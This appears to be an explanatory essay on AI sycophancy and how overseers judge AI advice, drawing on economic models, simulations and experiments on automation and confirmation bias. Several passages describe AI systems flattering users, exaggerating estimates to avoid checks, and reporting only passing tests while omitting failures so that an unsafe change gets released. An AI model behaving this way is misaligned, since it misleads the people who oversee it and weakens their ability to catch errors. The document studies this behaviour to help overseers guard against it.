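The third loss grows with the square of the distortion, so a small distortion adds very little to it. Making the distortion ten times smaller makes this loss a hundred times smaller but the benefit only ten times smaller. Cheng and Reshidi prove that the company therefore always gains from some distortion, no matter how users check.

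If users check every answer equally often, the second loss is the same whatever the AI answers. The company then only has to balance imitating the advertised AI against the risk that a check will expose the distortion. Its best policy is to multiply every difference between the AI's own estimate and the user's figure by the same factor, which is always greater than 1. The table applies this formula to an AI whose own estimate is 14%.

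| Share of answers that users check | Exaggeration factor | Reported saving |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.26 | 15.1% |
| A quarter | 1.18 | 14.7% |
| All | 1.09 | 14.4% |

In Gentzkow and Shapiro's model, better sources agree with the prior more often on yes-or-no questions, but their estimates stray further from it. Pressure to look reliable therefore leads a source to conform on yes-or-no questions and exaggerate in its estimates. An AI under the same pressure might approve a change too readily when asked whether it is safe, if the overseer already expects that it is. When asked how much the change will save, it might exaggerate how far the savings will differ from what the overseer expects.

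### When users check surprising answers more often

Many users accept an answer that fits their expectations and look harder at one that doesn't. The AI can therefore avoid checks by staying close to what the user believes. Cheng and Reshidi show that if users check surprising answers sufficiently more often, the best policy becomes sycophantic for some answers.

The AI in the table would benefit from being sycophantic if users never checked answers that matched their own figure but checked more than about 80% of those that differed even slightly. A much smaller difference in checking is enough when the advertised reliability is higher. In Cheng and Reshidi's main example, the advertised AI moves 97% of the way from the user's prior to its evidence, while the actual AI moves 30%. Users never check answers that match their expectations, and check at most a quarter of the rest. The best policy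 is still sycophantic for about 85% of the AI's assessments, and exaggerates only those furthest from the user's view. Users already check such distant answers about as often as they ever will, so exaggerating them further leads to few extra checks.

The difference arises because a check reveals much more in the main example. There, a typical check divides the user's odds that the AI is as reliable as advertised by about 15,000, even if the AI answers honestly. For the AI in the table, a typical check divides those odds by only about 1.3, so avoiding a check is worth much less.

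Sycophancy in this model also depends on the topic. It decreases where the AI is nearly as reliable as advertised, since there is little shortfall to conceal. It also decreases where the AI knows almost nothing, because its honest answers would barely differ from the user's prior, and the company has to move them further from that prior to make the AI look informed. A larger gap between advertised and actual reliability can therefore mean either more sycophancy or less.

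The model takes as given users' habits, which are not always sensible. A surprising estimate is more likely to come from the more reliable AI, so a user who only wanted an accurate estimate should check surprising answers less. Checking them more can make sense if more is at stake, for instance if an overseer takes the blame only for errors that led them to depart from the status quo. Confirmation bias also leads users to check surprising answers more. It distorts how people read the answers and, if enough users have it, could also make AI systems more sycophantic.

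### Distorted disagreement

Whether to discount an adviser's agreement, its disagreement or both depends on the adviser's incentives. Simple conformity makes only agreement less reliable, but if an adviser also objects in order to look independent, its warnings become less reliable too. An AI that exaggerates every difference between its estimate and the overseer's by the same factor will report the overseer's figure only if that is its actual estimate, so only its disagreement needs a discount for exaggeration.

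Suppose the overseer expects a saving of 10%, the AI reports 15.1%, and nobody checks its answers. If the AI is as reliable as advertised, 15.1% is its honest estimate, but if it is the weaker AI, its honest estimate is 14%. Without checks, the weaker AI exaggerates just enough for its answers to follow the same pattern as the reliable AI's, so the overseer can't tell from the answer which AI produced it. An overseer who thought the two equally likely beforehand should therefore settle on about 14.5%.

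In Cheng and Reshidi's main example, the AI's small disagreements with its overseer understate how far their assessments differ, while its largest ones overstate the difference. An overseer who discounted all disagreement would correct the largest ones but make the small ones even less accurate.

Cheng and Reshidi conclude that checking every answer equally only replaces flattery with exaggeration, so more checking doesn't eliminate dishonesty. But the exaggeration decreases as checking increases, and an overseer can correct for it if they know which AI they are dealing with and the factor by which it exaggerates.

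### Whether a trained model is like a strategic adviser

The adviser in these models works out which answer will earn the most. An AI can behave the same way without intending to, because training strengthens whatever tendencies receive high reward. If agreeable answers score higher, the AI will come to agree more, even if nothing inside it represents the goal of pleasing anyone. Prendergast's model therefore applies fairly directly, with raters in place of the boss and the reward score in place of pay.

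Morris's model applies less easily to AI because its adviser gives up accuracy now for influence later. An AI trained on one answer at a time gains nothing from a user's later trust. Training could create such a motive if it rewarded longer-term results, such as whether users return. Even without long-term rewards, developers who penalise sycophancy could train an AI to object needlessly if their tests counted every agreement with a user as flattery.

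In Cheng and Reshidi's model, the company is the strategist. It doesn't have to plan the distortion if it keeps adopting whichever version of its AI makes the best impression on users. The paper derives what such a company would do but doesn't measure whether any company behaves this way.

A strategic human adviser may change their answers as soon as the overseer starts checking differently. Unless a trained AI can detect the change from the conversation, it keeps the habits it learned from earlier raters and users until its developer retrains it. An overseer who starts checking every answer equally will catch more errors but won't make the AI's next answer less sycophantic. The right discount therefore depends partly on how those earlier raters and users checked the AI's answers.

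The evidence doesn't settle which incentive matters most. Cheng and Reshidi cite a 2026 finding that AI systems adopt a wrong answer from a self-described expert more often in international law than in elementary mathematics. Their model can explain this if AI systems are closer to their advertised reliability in elementary mathematics than in international law. But approval training could explain it too, because raters can check a sum more easily than a point of law.

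To separate the two explanations, a developer could train an AI to give estimates while raters check surprising and unsurprising answers at the same rate. If sycophancy comes only from raters who approve of agreement, raising that rate should move the AI's estimates closer to its own assessments, but not past them. If the pressure to look reliable also matters, the estimates should end up further from the raters' views than the AI's own assessments are.

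## Judging an adviser by how often it agrees

An overseer who knew an AI's accuracy and conformity rate could calculate how much weight its agreement deserves, but overseers often don't find out whether the advice was right. A college doesn't learn how a rejected applicant would have done, and an overseer who holds back a software change doesn't learn whether it would have failed. Without such results, overseers can compare an AI's answers only with their own opinions, so they may come to trust whichever AI agrees with them most.

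### Why accurate advisers tend to agree more

Suppose the overseer is right about a share r of changes, and an independent adviser has accuracy a on safe and unsafe changes alike. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so:

agreement rate = r × a + (1 − r) × (1 − a)

If the overseer is right 70% of the time, an adviser with 60% accuracy agrees 54% of the time, one with 90% accuracy agrees 66% of the time, and a perfect one agrees 70% of the time. The overseer can therefore rank independent advisers by accuracy without learning any of the correct answers. This works whenever the overseer is right more than half the time. At half, every adviser agrees equally often, and below half the ranking reverses.

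It takes more questions to tell advisers apart by how often they agree than by how often they are right. Over 100 questions, luck typically moves an agreement rate by about 5 points. The advisers with 60% and 90% accuracy differ by 30 points in how often they are right, but by only 12 points in how often they agree.

The psychologists Niccolò Pescetelli and Nick Yeung use this formula in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*. They note that people who treat an adviser's agreement rate as its accuracy will underestimate that accuracy unless they are always right themselves. An overseer who did this would judge the adviser with 90% accuracy to be only 66% accurate, and a perfect adviser to be no more accurate than the overseer.

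Overseers can learn more by giving extra weight to questions they feel sure about, which Pescetelli and Yeung call the agreement-in-confidence heuristic. If an overseer is 80% sure and the adviser disagrees, the overseer gives the adviser a 20% chance of being right instead of none. Suppose the overseer feels sure about half of the changes and is right about 90% of those, but guesses on the rest. On the guesses, both advisers agree with the overseer half the time. On the changes the overseer feels sure about, the adviser with 90% accuracy agrees 82% of the time and the one with 60% accuracy agrees 58% of the time. That gap of 24 points is twice the 12-point gap across all changes.

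A confident overseer can reasonably lose trust in an adviser after a single disagreement. Suppose the overseer is 95% sure that a change is safe, and thinks the AI is equally likely to be 90% accurate or to answer at random. If the AI answers "unsafe", the chance that it is 90% accurate falls from 50% to 22%. The overseer's confidence that the change is safe falls only to 89%, but it would have fallen to 68% if they had known the AI was 90% accurate. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (Noor and Yang, 2026) shows that doubt about a source can produce a form of confirmation bias even in someone who follows Bayes' rule. Its example is an email from a work acquaintance asking for money, a request so unlikely that the recipient suspects a scam.

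### Why the most agreeable adviser can be the worst

An adviser that conforms to its overseer's views also agrees more often, for reasons unrelated to accuracy. The table compares four advisers whose overseer is right 70% of the time.

| Adviser | How often it agrees | How often its answer is right | Likelihood ratio of its agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, 60% accurate | 54% | 60% | 1.5 |
| Honest, 90% accurate | 66% | 90% | 9 |
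| 90% accurate, conforms half the time | 83% | 80% | 1.73 |
| Always conforms | 100% | 70% | 1 |

An overseer who ranks these advisers by agreement will put the worst one first. Ranking them by accuracy would still put the pure conformist above the honest adviser with 60% accuracy, even though the honest adviser adds a little information and the conformist adds none. The conformist is right 70% of the time only because it copies an overseer who is right that often.

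Overseers who know their own accuracy can spot some of these cases. Even a perfect independent adviser would agree with this overseer only 70% of the time, so a long-run rate of 83% must come from conformity, shared evidence or shared errors. But an overseer who wrongly believes they are right 95% of the time will miss this sign. Using the formula, they would estimate the honest adviser's accuracy at 68%, when it is really 90%, and the accuracy of the adviser that conforms half the time at 87%.

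A lower agreement rate doesn't rule out conformity either. An adviser that is 60% accurate and conforms a quarter of the time agrees about 66% of the time, just like the honest adviser with 90% accuracy. But its agreement has a likelihood ratio of only 1.27, compared with 9 for the honest adviser.

### Learning whom to trust without feedback

Pescetelli and Yeung ran three experiments on how people judge advisers. Participants saw two boxes of dots for 0.16 seconds and judged which held more. The program adjusted the difficulty so that participants were right about 70% of the time. They stated their confidence, heard a virtual adviser's opinion and could then revise their answer. About half heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong, while the others received no feedback on individual answers.

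In the first experiment, with 46 participants, the advisers were independent and either 80% or 60% accurate. The more accurate advisers influenced participants' answers more, even when participants received no feedback. Participants also rated these advisers as more competent overall, although the difference fell just short of statistical significance in the group without feedback. People can therefore learn something about the accuracy of independent advisers from agreement alone.

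The second experiment, also with 46 participants, varied accuracy and agreement separately. Two of its four advisers were designed to agree with about 79% of a participant's correct answers. One also agreed with 83% of the wrong answers, which made it 60% accurate, while the other agreed with only 17% of them, which made it 80% accurate. The likelihood ratio of agreement was therefore about 0.94 for the less accurate adviser and 4.7 for the more accurate one. Yet the less accurate adviser agreed more often, 80% of the time compared with 60%.

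Without feedback, participants rated advisers as more competent when the advisers agreed with them more often, and accuracy showed no effect on the ratings. Accuracy had some effect on how much the advisers influenced participants' answers, but agreement had a larger effect. With feedback, accuracy mattered much more in the ratings, but participants still preferred advisers that agreed more often to equally accurate ones that agreed less.

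The third experiment, with 50 participants, tested the role of participants' confidence. All the advisers were 70% accurate and agreed equally often overall. When participants were right, a "bias-sharing" adviser agreed more if they were confident, an "anti-bias" adviser agreed more if they were unsure, and an unbiased adviser agreed at the same rate either way. Without feedback, participants rated the bias-sharing adviser highest, though only its lead over the unbiased adviser was statistically reliable. With feedback, they rated the anti-bias adviser highest. It was more useful than the bias-sharing one because it supported their correct answers when they were unsure and needed support most.

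### Trusting the AI more, or trusting oneself more

People use agreement to judge AI systems too. Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, asked online workers to predict whether people at speed-dating events would want to see their dates again. In the first of three randomized experiments, 301 participants began with 20 cases on which people usually feel confident. The researchers assigned each participant one of three AI models, which matched the majority's opinion on 40%, 70% or 100% of these cases. All three models were 70% accurate.

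Participants then judged 10 cases that people usually feel unsure about, and every model gave the same advice. Those whose model had agreed with them most often switched to its answer more often than those whose model had agreed least often. They also followed it more often when it was wrong, and believed it was more accurate.

In the second experiment, 466 participants learned after the first 20 cases that their model had been either 50% or 80% accurate. They then relied on the model more if it had been 80% accurate, and earlier agreement had no clear effect. A single accuracy figure may have worked better than the tones in the dot experiment because participants in that experiment had to keep track of four advisers' records themselves.

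An overseer who knows how accurate an adviser is can still learn from how often it agrees. An honest adviser with 80% accuracy agrees 62% of the time with an overseer who is right 70% of the time. The adviser in the table that conforms half the time is also right 80% of the time, but it agrees 83% of the time. Its agreement is weaker evidence that the overseer is right, with a likelihood ratio of 1.73 compared with 4 for the honest adviser. When two advisers are equally accurate, lower agreement usually counts in an adviser's favour.

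In the third experiment, Lu and Yin varied how confident people were when they agreed or disagreed with the model, again without giving feedback. Disagreeing with the model on cases they felt sure about made participants rely on it less, but only if they had also felt sure about the cases where they agreed with it. The researchers suggest that when people feel sure of their own answer, they treat a disagreement as an obvious mistake by the model.

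*Homophily and Incentive Effects in Use of Algorithms* (Fogliato, Fazelpour and colleagues, 2022) found much less effect on reliance. Its 493 participants predicted whether criminal defendants would be re-arrested within three years. In the first round, the researchers had the AI match each participant's prediction on one, five or nine of the 10 hard cases. In the second round, participants who had experienced more agreement relied on the AI little or no more than the others.

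Agreement raised participants' confidence in their own predictions, but only when they had not received feedback on the outcomes. On a five-point scale, those whose AI matched five predictions were 0.38 points more confident than those whose AI matched one. Matching nine instead of five added perhaps another 0.17. This extra confidence had no basis, because the researchers produced the agreement by switching between two AI models to get the answer they needed.

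The two studies may have found different results because they used different cases. Lu and Yin varied agreement on cases that people felt sure about, while Fogliato and colleagues varied it on hard cases, where participants were right only 45% of the time. Agreement on such cases is almost no evidence of an adviser's accuracy, so participants had little reason to rely on the AI more. They did become more confident in themselves, which is a separate danger because a more confident overseer may ask for less advice or stop checking sooner.

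### How a small shared bias distorts trust

An adviser that shares the overseer's bias can agree too often without copying anyone. Gentzkow, Wong and Zhang (2025), in *Ideological Bias and Trust in Information Sources*, model people who learn which news sources to trust by comparing the reports with their own reasoning. These people know their reasoning is imprecise but wrongly assume it is unbiased. In the model, accuracy is correlation with the truth, from 0 (no relation) to 1 (a perfect match).

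The same thing could happen to an overseer who estimates the savings from many software changes. Suppose the overseer's estimates have a correlation of 0.2 with the truth and 0.1 with the development team's hopes, which are unrelated to the truth. Reports from an AI that just repeats the team's hopes have a correlation of 0.1 with the overseer's estimates. Reports from an unbiased AI that have a correlation of 0.4 with the truth have a correlation of only 0.4 × 0.2, or 0.08, with the overseer's estimates.

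An overseer who assumes their own reasoning is unbiased will divide each of these figures by 0.2 to estimate the AI's accuracy. They will conclude that the worthless AI has an accuracy of 0.5 and the useful one 0.4, and more data will only make them surer. If their own estimates correlated 0.8 with the truth and had the same small bias, they would give the worthless AI an accuracy of only 0.125. Overseers who know little about a subject are therefore most at risk, although they need advice most.

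Gentzkow and colleagues find that people in this position can also become overconfident in their own reasoning, and that a wider range of sources does not necessarily help. Pescetelli and Yeung reached a more hopeful result in simulations of two groups with opposite biases. The biases persisted when feedback was scarce and members chose whom to consult based on trust, but faded when members consulted one another at random. The difference is that the simulated people could revise their biases, while those in Gentzkow and colleagues' model never suspect they have any.

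### A simulated conversation with a sycophantic chatbot

A sycophantic AI changes its answers as the user's opinion changes, which can create a feedback loop. The 100-round conversations that Chandra and colleagues simulated show how this works. The user starts at 50% on a yes-or-no question, and each round has four steps:

1. The user voices one of the two views at random, in proportion to their current belief. A user who is 70% sure of a view voices it 70% of the time.
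2. The chatbot privately draws two facts, each with a 60% chance of pointing to the right answer.
3. With a probability equal to its sycophancy rate, the chatbot gives whatever reply best supports the view the user just voiced, inventing it if necessary. Otherwise it reports one of the two facts at random.
4. The user revises their belief using Bayes' rule, and the next round begins.

A naive user assumes that the chatbot always picks facts at random, and so multiplies the odds by 1.5 for every supporting reply. If one side gets twelve more replies than the other, this user's confidence in it rises from 50% to above 99%. Even an honest chatbot will, by chance, mislead the user this badly in about 0.7% of conversations.

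The researchers ran 10,000 conversations at each sycophancy rate and counted how often the user became at least 99% sure of the false answer. Even at a rate of 0.1, naive users made this error significantly more often than they did with an honest chatbot. At a rate of 1, the chatbot provides no information about the truth, so about half of these users become certain of the false answer. A user who by chance leans toward one answer early hears more support for it, voices it more often and eventually becomes certain of it.

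To isolate the effect of this loop, Chandra and colleagues also simulated a chatbot that invented replies at random, regardless of the user's opinion. At every rate above zero, it led naive users to false certainty less often than the sycophantic chatbot did.

Informed users know that the chatbot may be sycophantic, but not how often. They start by treating every sycophancy rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then revise their beliefs about the chatbot and the question together after each reply. Their rate of false certainty was far lower, on the order of 1%, but it stayed above the level for an honest chatbot at sycophancy rates of 0.1 to 0.5. It began to decline at a sycophancy rate of about 0.6.

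### Why selected true facts still mislead

A chatbot that never invents anything can mislead a naive user by choosing which facts to report. The table shows how likely the next reply is to support the false answer, given how sure the user already is of it. Both sycophantic chatbots in the table try to support the user in every round.

| Chatbot | User 50% sure of the false answer | 70% sure | 90% sure |
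|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Sycophantic, reports only true facts | 40% | 50% | 59% |
| Sycophantic, invents support | 50% | 70% | 90% |

Most of the honest chatbot's replies point toward the truth however wrong the user is, so users tend to correct their errors. The sycophantic chatbot that reports only true facts can support a false view in 64% of the rounds in which the user voices it, because at least one of its two facts points the wrong way that often. Once a user is more than about 71% sure of the false answer, most of the facts they hear support it, and a naive user tends to drift further from the truth.

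An overseer who is 70% sure that an unsafe change is safe is almost at this point. If they keep telling the chatbot that the change is safe, it might report the tests that passed and leave out the ones that failed. Every statement would be true, so checking each one would not reveal the problem. The overseer would also have to check for missing results.

Restricting the chatbot to true facts reduced false certainty among naive users but did not eliminate it. For informed users, selected facts were more dangerous than inventions. Chandra and colleagues suggest this is because selection is harder to detect. At a sycophancy rate of 1, a chatbot that can invent support never contradicts the user, so informed users soon recognize the sycophancy. One that reports only true facts must sometimes contradict the user, so it looks more like an honest source. With the truthful chatbot, false certainty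 among informed users therefore kept rising with the sycophancy rate instead of declining at high rates.

### Can an ideal reasoner be misled?

An informed user who reasons perfectly can still be misled, even though their beliefs are right on average, meaning that the claims they are 99% sure of turn out to be true 99% of the time. So a user who starts at 50% can become 99% sure of the false answer in no more than about 1% of conversations.

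That limit is an average over all the sycophancy rates the user considered possible, but any particular chatbot has only one rate. Everyone who uses a chatbot with a moderate rate can face a higher risk than the average, while users of an obviously sycophantic chatbot face a lower one. If a billion people used the chatbot, a rise of a tenth of a percentage point in that risk would leave a million more people certain of something false.

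In the simulations, informed users of a mildly sycophantic chatbot moved toward the truth on average, but some still became almost certain of the false answer. Average accuracy is a poor guide if the worst errors do most of the harm, as when the harm from one unsafe release outweighs the benefits of many safe ones.

Chandra and colleagues compare this to a prosecutor who can win more convictions by choosing what evidence to produce, even though the judge knows exactly how the prosecutor chooses it. The same can happen in Case 2, where the overseer starts out 70% confident that a change is safe and needs to be 80% confident to release it. Suppose a developer designs an AI to secure as many releases as possible, and the overseer knows how it works. The AI approves every safe change and just over 58% of unsafe ones, so its approval raises the overseer's confidence to just over 80%.

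This confidence is correct, since about 80% of the changes the AI approves are safe. But the overseer releases an unsafe change about 17.5% of the time, compared with 3% if they follow the honest AI that is 90% accurate and never if they don't ask for advice. The advice gains them almost nothing, because the losses from unsafe releases nearly cancel out the gains from safe ones.

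## Automation bias and confirmation bias in people who use AI advice

Unlike an ideal reasoner, real people may weigh an AI's answers incorrectly. Someone with automation bias would follow an AI even when their own evidence points the other way, while someone with confirmation bias would follow it mainly when it agrees with them.

Automation bias and confirmation bias both lead people to accept AI advice too readily when it agrees with them, so researchers can only tell the two apart when the AI disagrees. But following an AI that disagrees can also be correct. For example, an overseer who is 70% sure that a software change is safe is right to block it after an accurate, independent AI answers "unsafe". Researchers therefore often deliberately give participants wrong advice, along with enough information to reject it.

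### Errors of commission and omission

Research on automation bias began in aviation, where autopilots did not eliminate crashes, partly because crews became complacent. *Black Box Warning*, a review of AI in infectious disease medicine, quotes Skitka and colleagues' conclusion that automated cues make people less likely to seek or fully process other information.

People make a commission error when they act on a wrong output. As an example, *Black Box Warning* cites a study of electrocardiograms that computers had misread as showing atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and some patients received drugs they didn't need.

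*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an eye-tracking study of omission errors, which occur when people miss something because the machine didn't flag it. Ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI missed, their median detection rate was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that the readers also looked at these cases less. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors, so it doesn't show how large the effect is in ordinary screening.

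Omission errors matter for confirming advice because the absence of a warning can confirm what someone already believes. Most screening scans are healthy, so a reader usually expects to find nothing, and the absence of a prompt supports that expectation. Even a system that shows only its warnings therefore partly reveals its agreement to a reader who knows that it flags whatever it rates as suspicious.

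### Following wrong advice

The best-known evidence for automation bias comes from *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale, with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system seem credible, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
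|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The experiment compares right suggestions with wrong ones, so the drop combines the benefit of good advice with the harm of bad advice. Readers who noticed that the first ten suggestions were right also had some reason to trust the later ones. Sánchez points out that the AI's error rate was far higher than that of systems in clinical use, and that no patient's care depended on the ratings. The experiment shows that wrong suggestions can mislead even very experienced radiologists, but it doesn't show how often this happens in practice.

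A randomized trial by Qazi, Ali and colleagues, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, studied 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult or ignore ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the physicians, the researchers had inserted serious errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. About 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

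Physicians given AI recommendations without errors scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those given errors in three of six cases. Their first-choice diagnosis was correct 90.5% of the time, compared with 76.1% for the second group. If both groups did equally well on the three cases without errors, the second group was right about 62% of the time on the other three, so the errors made them considerably less accurate, but they still diagnosed most of those cases correctly.

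The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice was worse than none. Another experiment suggests it can be. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, cites a study in which 223 healthcare professionals were significantly less accurate with wrong AI recommendations than without AI.

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether physicians would notice an AI's errors if they could see the results of their own decisions. In the first of two experiments, 105 physicians treated 60 fictitious patients, one at a time. An AI had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. After deciding whether to give the drug, the physician learned whether the patient had recovered. The labels were meaningless, since 70% of patients in both groups recovered with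 the drug and 20% without it.

The physicians treated 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 56% of the others. They then rated the drug's effectiveness on a scale from 0 to 100, where the correct answer was 50. Their average ratings were 69.5 for the first group and 51 for the second. In the other experiment, with 118 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with or without the drug, so the correct rating was 0, but the average ratings were 67.6 and 47.2.

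The physicians' choices helped make the labels look right. In the experiment with the useless drug, they treated about 23 of the 30 patients labelled highly sensitive and 11 of the 30 others. So they saw about 16 recoveries after treatment in the first group and 8 in the second, although the recovery rate was the same in both. Someone who counted recoveries without comparing treated and untreated patients would conclude that the AI was right. Vinas and colleagues suggest that automation bias and confirmation bias may both have contributed. Someone overseeing an AI may accept its claim, then collect evidence in a way that confirms it.

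Vinas and colleagues concede that sensible deference may partly explain the physicians' behaviour. The disease was invented, so the physicians had no knowledge of their own to check the labels against, and nobody told them whether the AI had been validated. Deference explains the treatment decisions better than it explains the final ratings, which the physicians gave after seeing 60 outcomes.

### Is it the machine or the advice?

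People also follow wrong advice from other people. Sánchez describes an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, attributed to either an AI or a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount in both cases. Part of what researchers call automation bias may therefore be a general tendency to follow advice when unsure.

A larger experiment did find extra deference to machines, but only when the suggested grade was too harsh. Dolan (2026), in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, reports on a study of more than 1,300 Greek teachers by Sofoklis Goulas, Rigissa Megalokonomou and Panagiotis Sotirakopoulos. Each teacher saw a student's work, a checklist showing which parts were correct, and a suggested grade of 5 out of 10. The work deserved either 8 or 2.

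Teachers graded students' work after seeing a suggested grade that they believed came from either an AI or a colleague. When the work deserved an 8 and the suggestion was too low, their final grades were 22% further from the correct one if they believed the suggestion came from an AI. When the work deserved a 2, the supposed source made no difference. The teachers deferred more to AI when it was harsh, even though they rated it as less fair and less competent than a human colleague. They seem to have taken harshness as a sign of rigour. People who oversee AI may therefore fail to correct it even when they say they distrust it.

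### Preferring advice that agrees

*Just like I thought* (Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023) tested the two predictions against each other with 124 Dutch police officers. The officers read about a burglary, a cash machine robbery and a stabbing, and for each chose one of two places to go to intercept the fleeing suspects. A mock AI recommended one of the two. The researchers had interviewed other officers to learn which place police experience would favour. For example, officers would expect to wait for cash machine robbers near a motorway, because these robbers usually flee on one in a fast car.

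Across 294 responses, officers trusted the AI more when its recommendation matched their professional judgment, and those who trusted it more were more likely to follow it. Explaining the recommendation had no significant effect. Selten and colleagues conclude that confirmation bias is the greater risk in this kind of work.

The difference in trust was fairly small. On a scale from 1 to 7, average trust was about 5.25 when the recommendation fitted the officers' training and 4.87 when it didn't, so officers still leaned toward trusting an AI that contradicted their training. The researchers inferred each officer's view from interviews with others, instead of asking for the officer's own choice before showing the recommendation. The scenarios also had no correct answer, so the experiment can't show whether the preference for agreement led to worse decisions.

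Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc call a related pattern selective adherence, in which people follow an algorithm's advice when it matches their existing beliefs or stereotypes and disregard it otherwise. According to Selten and colleagues' summary of this research, algorithmic advice did not override decision-makers' stereotypes, and people were more likely to trust advice that fitted those stereotypes. A human overseer who shares an AI's prejudice would therefore be a poor safeguard against it.

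Anna Bashkirova and Dario Krpan found a similar preference in 2024 among psychologists who received AI recommendations on triage, the sorting of patients by urgency. The psychologists were more willing to accept a recommendation that matched their own judgment. According to *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024), psychologists who considered themselves more expert were more sceptical of recommendations that differed from their judgment.

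Rosbach and colleagues looked for the same effect in numerical estimates. They asked 28 pathology professionals to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 images. Two weeks later, the participants estimated the same images again, this time with an AI's estimate shown. They had a ten-second timer on half of the images.

The researchers examined images on which participants had erred by more than five percentage points both times, and calculated how much the first estimate and the AI's figure each contributed to the final estimate. When the AI's figure was within 15 points of the participant's first estimate, it had a weight of 0.60 and the first estimate had 0.25. When it was further away, the weights were 0.43 and 0.47. Participants were also more confident when the AI agreed with them, averaging 3.87 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.24 when it disagreed.

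The method makes these weights hard to interpret. For the agreeing cases, the researchers kept only those in which the first estimate, the AI's figure and the final estimate were all wrong in the same direction. They did not filter the disagreeing cases this way, so the two sets differ in more than agreement. Also, no participants estimated the images twice without AI. A participant who ignored the AI and looked again would still appear to give it some weight, because their second estimate and the AI's figure both depend on what is in the image.

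Time pressure increased participants' reliance on the AI from 0.49 to 0.55, on a scale where 0 means ignoring its estimate and 1 means adopting it. Time pressure also seemed to weaken the confirmation effect. For each extra point between a participant's first estimate and the AI's, the final estimate ended up another 0.65 points from the AI's without the timer and 0.56 points with it. But both results may simply show that the timer made people rely on the AI more. Someone who always moved 35% of the way toward the AI's estimate, however large the gap, would produce the 0.65, and someone who always moved 44% of the way would produce the 0.56.

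### False confirmation

*Cognitive Challenges in Human-AI Collaboration* (Rosenbacke, 2025) classifies the errors of people who use AI by who was wrong at the start. The last column applies this classification to an overseer who judges 70% of changes correctly and an independent AI that is 90% accurate.

| Overseer's first view | AI's answer | Possible error | Share of changes |
|---|---|---|---|
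| Right | Right | None | 63% |
| Wrong | Right | True conflict: the overseer ignores good advice | 27% |
| Right | Wrong | False conflict: the overseer follows bad advice | 7% |
| Wrong | Wrong | False confirmation: the AI supports the overseer's mistake | 3% |

Rosenbacke asked eleven physicians to diagnose recurrent ear infections in children, first alone, then with an AI's diagnosis, and finally with an explanation of that diagnosis. They made 330 diagnoses and described their reasoning aloud. More than two thirds of all errors were false confirmations, in which the AI agreed with a physician's wrong diagnosis. The physicians almost never changed a wrong diagnosis after the AI had confirmed it, and in the interviews they seemed to trust the confirmation blindly.

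False confirmation is the hardest of these errors to notice because no disagreement prompts a check. Suppose the overseer investigates every disagreement and always finds the right answer. They will correct every error except those in the 3% of cases where both they and the AI are wrong, yet their records will show every disagreement resolved correctly.

This example also shows why the share of errors due to false confirmation is a poor measure of how dangerous it is. The same false confirmations account for all of the few errors made by an overseer who resolves every conflict correctly, 3 of every 10 made by one who always follows the AI, and 3 of every 30 made by one who always ignores it. A share of two thirds can therefore mean that people handled disagreements well, or that they and the AI tended to make the same mistakes.

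In a false confirmation, the AI agrees with a person who is already wrong, so it does harm only by preventing doubt or further checking. A false conflict leads the person to replace a right answer with a wrong one. Rosenbacke and colleagues reanalysed 4,512 melanoma diagnoses by 109 clinicians and found that new errors from false conflicts cancelled out most of the improvement from good advice. A large proportion of the clinicians' errors were false confirmations.

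Rosenbacke uses these results to reject a proposal that physicians treat AI as a second opinion and take no further action when it agrees with them. Rosenbacke is right that agreement doesn't rule out error, but in the example, checking an agreement would reveal a mistake only 4.5% of the time (3 ÷ 66), while every disagreement contains one. Checking agreements is worthwhile mainly when a mistake would have serious consequences, or when the overseer and the AI are likely to make the same errors.

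People may also be more easily persuaded by an AI that shares their errors. Rosbach and colleagues cite a study in which people agreed more with an AI that made humanlike errors than with an equally accurate one whose errors were unlike people's. If so, people are more receptive to an AI whose agreement is weaker evidence that they are right.

### Why the findings differ

The experiments that found people following wrong advice mostly differ in design from those that found a preference for agreement.

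| Experiment | Did participants answer before seeing the advice? | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | No | Radiologists often followed wrong suggestions |
| Vinas and colleagues | No | Physicians treated patients according to meaningless labels |
| Selten and colleagues | No, but their training favoured one answer | Officers trusted advice more if it fitted their training |
| Rosbach and colleagues | Yes | Pathologists gave more weight to figures near their own |
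| Rosenbacke | Yes | Physicians almost never revised errors that the AI confirmed |

People can prefer advice that agrees with them only if they already have a view. The physicians in the invented-disease study had no view until the AI gave them one. The police officers already had a view from experience, though nobody asked them to state it. People who answer before seeing the AI's advice may find it harder to change their minds. Rosenbacke also found commitment bias, in which physicians kept a wrong diagnosis after the AI contradicted it.

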